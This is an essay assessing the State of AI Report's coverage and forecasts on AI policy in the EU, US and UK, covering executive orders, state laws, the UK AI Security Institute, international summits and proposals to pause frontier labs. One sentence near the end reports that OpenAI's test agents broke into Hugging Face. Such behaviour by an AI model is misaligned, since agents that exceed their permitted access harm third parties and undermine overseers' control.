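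There was better evidence for grading the forecast as partly correct. By mid-2025 the Commission had raised the possibility of delaying parts of the Act, so officials were having second thoughts, but they had not yet softened it. In July, Stratfor judged in *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) that internal and American pressure would "likely force" the EU to delay or amend the law. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, about six weeks after the year covered by Benaich and Chalmers's forecast had ended. They had predicted the right direction but expected the change too soon, and their explanation was incomplete because it left out pressure from Washington.

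### From Biden's order to Trump's action plan

The early editions mostly describe American rules as missing. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth observed that Congress had "proposed, and ignored" an algorithmic accountability bill, and they headlined a slide on the annual defence bill "AI provisions are smuggled through military legislation". Two years later Benaich discussed the US under the headline "Hybrid models: The best or worst of both worlds?" He pointed out that leading developers had promised the White House outside evaluations of their models without specifying who would do them, and that the developers could in theory ignore the results.

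He also wrote that the US was "unlikely to pass a federal AI law anytime soon". Congress has still not passed a general AI law, but it has passed narrower ones, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as covering intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 18 days after the 2023 edition came out. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This made Benaich's description of American policy as largely voluntary out of date. But he was right that Congress wouldn't act, so the new duties depended on an order that a later president could revoke. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025,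 his first day back in office.

Benaich's 2025 launch essay doesn't mention the repeal. He wrote that the US government was "turning capitalist" by taking stakes in companies such as Intel. He also discussed exports of the American "AI Stack", which were part of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The plan had three parts. The first aimed to speed up innovation, mainly by removing regulation. DGA Group's *AI Summer Update 2025* (2025) describes the second as a push for infrastructure, with faster approvals for data centres and chip factories. The third combined government support for exports of the American AI stack with tighter restrictions on rivals, above all China. Trump's plan offered developers help with permits and foreign sales, whereas Biden had required them to give the government information about their most powerful models.

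That year Benaich judged Europe by whether its governments had met a deadline and the US by what it had announced. On 9 October he wrote that the stack "exports compute, models, and compliance to allies", but under Trump's order the Commerce Department still had almost two weeks to set up the programme. The launch essay has no figure for American exports to compare with the number of compliant states, which was three.

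### Control over frontier models

By October 2026 Benaich had turned to a different theme, under the heading "Washington is asserting control over frontier AI". In the launch essay he observes that governments are deciding who may use these models and for what, although they own no shares in the developers and hold no board seats.

His main example is a US export directive of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals, both abroad and in the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The approach wasn't new, because US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

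Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone. Benaich doesn't explain why this was necessary, but the likely reason is that an AI company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from but not the customer's nationality. A French engineer in Boston would look the same as an American colleague. Checking every user's nationality would have taken time, and leaving the models on in the meantime would have risked breaking the directive. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access.

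Benaich concludes that Washington can withdraw critical technology from the rest of the world "with immediate effect". The episode, though short, supports him. American customers lost access too, so US companies that depended on either model had much the same problem as European ones. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute calls the directive a shock to Europe and argues that the contest over AI is now between governments and developers as well as between states.

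In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted access for any lawful use. Under the Pentagon's terms, Congress, the courts and the department itself would set the limits, and Anthropic would have no say if those limits became looser. The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can't remove an AI company's executives. Anthropic can answer that a supplier is free to decide what it sells, and that the law may not have caught up with what its models make possible.

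Benaich doesn't take a side, writing that developers and governments are "contesting who sets the boundaries", which is restrained for an investor whose firm backs defence companies. He also leaves out the Pentagon's other suppliers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* mentions an agreement with Google for "all lawful uses", which surprised some of the company's AI researchers. If one leading developer accepts terms that another refuses, the Pentagon can get much of what it wants without forcing anyone.

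Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence of government control than the export directive, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and risk losing a customer, but it had to obey the directive. Benaich's heading fits the directive well. The administration that abolished Biden's reporting duties also interrupted the use of two frontier models, which those duties had never done.

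### A forecast about state laws

The US has no general federal AI law, so much of the regulation has come from the states. California requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of frontier models and to report certain safety incidents. Patel's *AI Governance in 2025* lists New York and Texas among the other states that enacted significant AI laws that year. Developers and their allies in Washington wanted Congress to pre-empt such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

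Three months later, the 2025 edition forecast that Trump would issue "an executive order to ban state AI legislation that is found unconstitutional" by the Supreme Court. The wording could mean that the Court would strike down either the state laws or the order, but State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, written before the grading, makes clear that it meant the order. The forecast therefore required both an order banning state AI laws and a ruling against it. Benaich's launch essay shortened this to "Trump bans state AI laws", leaving out the ruling, which was the harder condition to meet.

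Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in federal court, for example on the grounds that they interfere with trade between states or conflict with federal law. The task force started work in January 2026. The order also used federal funding to put pressure on states, and it exempted laws on child safety, data centre permits and state purchasing. It didn't ban any state laws, and a president has no general power to cancel them by order. The first condition was therefore met only loosely, because the order had the same aim as a ban but used a weaker method.

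That method also made the second condition less likely to be met. If the task force sues California, the judges have to decide whether California's law is valid, but they needn't rule on the order. A state that lost federal money could challenge the order more directly, but its case would still have to go through the lower courts. The 2026 edition came only ten months after the order, very little time for a case to reach a Supreme Court decision.

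In October 2026 the State of AI Report graded the forecast a partial, on the grounds that the order had targeted state laws through lawsuits and funding but no matching Supreme Court decision had been found. This fits the scorecard's general definition of a partial, but it conflicts with the standard the report had published for this forecast. The essay said that if the lawsuits "never mature to the Court within the window", "the miss is ours". The lawsuits hadn't reached the Court, so the grade should have been a miss, which would lower the score for policy forecasts from 64% to 57%.

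The forecast was still useful on the politics, because Benaich saw that the administration would try again after losing in the Senate. He had a strong hint, though, from the AI Action Plan, which directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. He also seems to expect the states to keep legislating, since one of the open forecasts in the 2026 edition is that a state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents.

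## British policy and the international safety summits

Britain has no general AI law either, but the State of AI Report covers it at length because both original authors worked in London. In June 2023, eight months after Hogarth's last edition, the government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which would study the risks of the most capable models. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) recorded.

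### Hogarth's case for slowing down

Two months before his appointment, Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns on its own and can transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build one with little democratic oversight and no reliable way to control the result. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 100-million-fold in ten years, while few researchers worked on alignment. He argued that governments would have to step in because competition gave each company a reason to continue even if its own staff were worried.

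Hogarth's most concrete proposal was "the Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Researchers could try to build God-like AI only there, and companies could sell such a system only once it was provably safe. Governments would have to detect secret attempts elsewhere, including in rival states. Nobody knows how to prove such a system safe, so the restriction might never end, though Hogarth could reply that a system nobody can prove safe should stay on the Island.

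Much of this thinking was already in *State of AI Report 2022*, in which Benaich and Hogarth (2022) counted about 300 safety researchers at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. They called the field "extremely neglected" and noted that its total funding was less than DeepMind alone had spent in 2018. They also forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into alignment organisations as people noticed "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety", a phrase that presupposes the danger.

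That forecast counts as correct because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion, although it spends much of its money building frontier models. Hogarth had disclosed in the 2022 deck that he had personally invested in Anthropic. According to the government, he sold his holdings in companies building frontier models when he took the post.

In another 2022 forecast, which resembles the Island, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that "a proposal to regulate AGI Labs like Biosafety Labs" would get backing from "an elected UK, US or EU politician". Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work at one of four biosafety levels, each with stricter containment than the last. The State of AI Report lists the forecast as a miss, on the grounds that calls for regulation had grown but nobody had backed the biosafety approach. The grade is strict by the scorecard's later standards. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then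 the Labour Party's digital spokesperson, expressed much the same idea when she said that AI developers should need licences similar to those for medicines or nuclear power.

The report's tone changed after Hogarth left. In the 2023 deck, Benaich advised readers to take the material on catastrophic risk "with a grain of salt". He covered the open letter of March 2023, in which 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and followed it with a slide of "sceptics hitting back". A year later, Benaich and Chalmers titled a slide "Safetyism to accelerationism: a major vibe shift has occurred". Critics of safety campaigners use the word "safetyism".

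Hogarth's departure is only part of the explanation. ChatGPT had turned a specialist concern into a public argument, and an annual review had to cover both sides. The report's contributors changed in other ways too. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a research assistant on the 2022 edition, later advised the British government on AI, and Alex Chalmers joined from a consultancy where he had advised technology companies, including AI labs.

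Benaich was still somewhat concerned about safety. In the 2025 launch essay for Air Street Press, he called safety budgets "anemic" because 11 American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, less than frontier labs "burn in a day". His comparison exaggerates the neglect because it leaves out the labs' own safety teams and counts everything the labs spend, including chips.

### Praise for the Institute, doubts about computing

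The 2022 report is the most flattering about Britain. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that the country was "taking the lead" on acknowledging catastrophic risks, and supported this with five quotations from the government's 2021 AI strategy, including a promise to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned AGI" seriously. Britain had not yet done much to act on these statements.

When the government set out its policy in a March 2023 white paper, it chose not to legislate. Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024) describes the approach as empowering existing regulators to regulate AI in their own sectors. For example, the medicines regulator would judge diagnostic software, and the financial regulator would oversee automated lending. This avoids a new bureaucracy and uses people who know the industry. It works less well for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector. No regulator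 is clearly responsible for such a model before someone builds a product with it.

Benaich described this policy neutrally in 2023 but doubted that it would last, noting that the government had stopped using the term "light-touch". He was warmer about the Taskforce, which had £100 million and early access to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said it appeared to be a "world-first" and disclosed that his former co-author led it. He was praising a friend's team, but the claim was reasonable because no other government had yet recruited researchers from industry and universities to test frontier models.

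In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers reported that the new Labour government intended to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. They wrote in a headline that Britain was moving towards legislation "(slowly)", and noted that the timetable had slipped after industry objected. More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill.

No law requires companies to give the Institute their models, so it has to ask for them. Benaich and Chalmers list its functions as testing advanced models before release, building expertise inside government and working with other countries. They report that Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and that Google DeepMind provided some of its Gemini models. They also describe a debate about whether the Institute should concentrate on setting standards, because testing depends more on "the goodwill of industry". A company that dislikes the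 results could offer less access next time.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Longterm Wiki, its focus moved towards cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and child abuse, and it gained a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. In the 2025 launch essay, Benaich wrote that Britain and the US had "rebranded" safety as security. The word fits Britain fairly well because, despite its new work on crime, the Institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

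The report has been more critical of Britain's public computing. In 2023 Benaich found that researchers could use fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips through public clouds. A government review had recommended a cluster of 3,000 chips, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wanted 30,000. A year later, under the heading "Public compute efforts pale in comparison to private", Benaich and Chalmers reported that ministers had frozen plans for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The criticism was fair at the time, but the government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

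Benaich's 2026 launch essay leaves out British policy, despite several developments that year. In April the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and it has a further £2 billion to upgrade AI and quantum capabilities, according to UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. Cavanaugh and Singer report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that some data centres face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America.

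Cavanaugh and Singer argue that Britain can use its specialist companies and the Institute's expertise to bargain for access to American and Chinese AI. The Institute was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Like Benaich, they want leverage, but their approach would cost far less than training a succession of European frontier models. It is also less secure, because Anthropic can withdraw access and Washington can forbid it, as the export directive of June 2026 showed.

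### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain also started the summits. Before the first one, Benaich wrote in the 2023 edition that the government was trying to position the country as "the world's leading safety research hub". The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government said that 28 governments, including China and the United States, had signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Participants also commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

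A smaller group made a more practical commitment. The UK government says that "a number of countries" and the companies developing frontier models agreed to state-led testing before release. China was not among them. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the new British and American institutes as more tangible results than the declaration. This is reasonable because an institute can hire people and test models.

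At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards compatible rules and to link their institutes in a network. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* reports that the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the network the "Bletchley effect" in action. Sixteen companies also promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. These were the most specific promises of either summit, yet Benaich and Chalmers leave them out of their 2024 slide on the summits, which they call the start of "a bigger process" with "high-level and non-binding" results.

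The same slide includes the 2023 forecast "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments". The State of AI Report grades it a hit because the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul remained voluntary. The grade does not account for the Council of Europe's legally binding treaty on AI, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024. The treaty had not taken effect by then and leaves governments wide discretion, so "limited progress" was still correct. The forecast was also easy, because binding agreements usually take years.

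Benaich and Chalmers were more accurate about France, the next host. In October 2024 they reported that the French government wanted to move the discussion "away from safety" and towards the benefits of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI, and US Vice President JD Vance said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and British officials said the text did too little on global governance and national security.

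Benaich doesn't mention the Paris summit in his 2025 launch essay, but he writes that the network of institutes "has collapsed" and that Washington had "ditched attending meetings altogether". Losing American participation was serious because most of the companies to be tested are American. But "collapsed" was too strong, because two months later the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation", and Britain became its coordinator.

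The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused mainly on spreading the use of AI, especially in poorer countries. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Leading companies promised to share anonymous data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Benaich's 2026 launch essay doesn't cover this summit either. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) lists Geneva as the host for 2027.

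The report mostly presents the move away from safety as a loss where it affects testing and research. In 2024 Benaich and Chalmers hoped that "more motivated governments" could keep up the momentum, and the words "collapsed" and "anemic" in 2025 express regret. But Benaich welcomed the investment boom in the same essay and presented pressure to pause the EU AI Act as a response to Europe falling behind. He appears to want governments to understand frontier models without adding many rules for the companies that build them. That position is coherent, and it also suits Benaich's interests as an investor in AI companies.

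The 2025 edition predicted that a "deepfake/agent-driven cyber attack" would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". The State of AI Report grades this forecast a partial because AI risks reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, though it concedes that it had not established that an attack set off an emergency debate. The grade should have been a miss, because the Council had already held an ordinary debate on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair, and another one does not count towards the forecast.

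### Who could make a lab stop

By 2026 the leaders of frontier labs were making a version of Hogarth's argument. Benaich writes in the launch essay that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, after its test agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused or reversed selected research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and employees of several labs then called for slower gains in capability and for international coordination. Lab leaders disagree about outside evaluation and how much each company should decide for itself.

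Benaich says that proposals for a pause "now" distinguish research on new capabilities from serving existing customers, but the 2023 letter already made that distinction by asking only for a pause in training. A pause of this kind is cheaper because a company can keep selling its current models. He then asks who can require a pause, what would allow work to restart and how anyone would verify compliance, adding only that it "won't be easy."

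So far, most pauses have been voluntary, so the companies can restart when they choose. The June directive interrupted access to two models but did not stop any training. In November, a month after the edition came out, Amodei proposed giving the US government power to block risky training runs, but he opposed a general pause.

The conditions for a restart are harder to settle. A fixed period, such as the six months in the 2023 letter, is easy to check but may end before anyone has solved the problem. A safety test is more relevant, but its result depends on who designs it. Verification is difficult because training models and serving customers can use the same chips, so inspectors could locate a large data centre and still not know which it was doing.

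The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It still supports some preparation now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres. Benaich takes a less definite position, treating a slowdown as a practical problem without saying whether he wants one.

Britain made its own proposal on 30 November 2026, too late for the edition. In an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks could help with verification, but the outline doesn't specify who could order a lab to stop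 or decide when it may start again. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the Institute still depends on companies to let it test their models.
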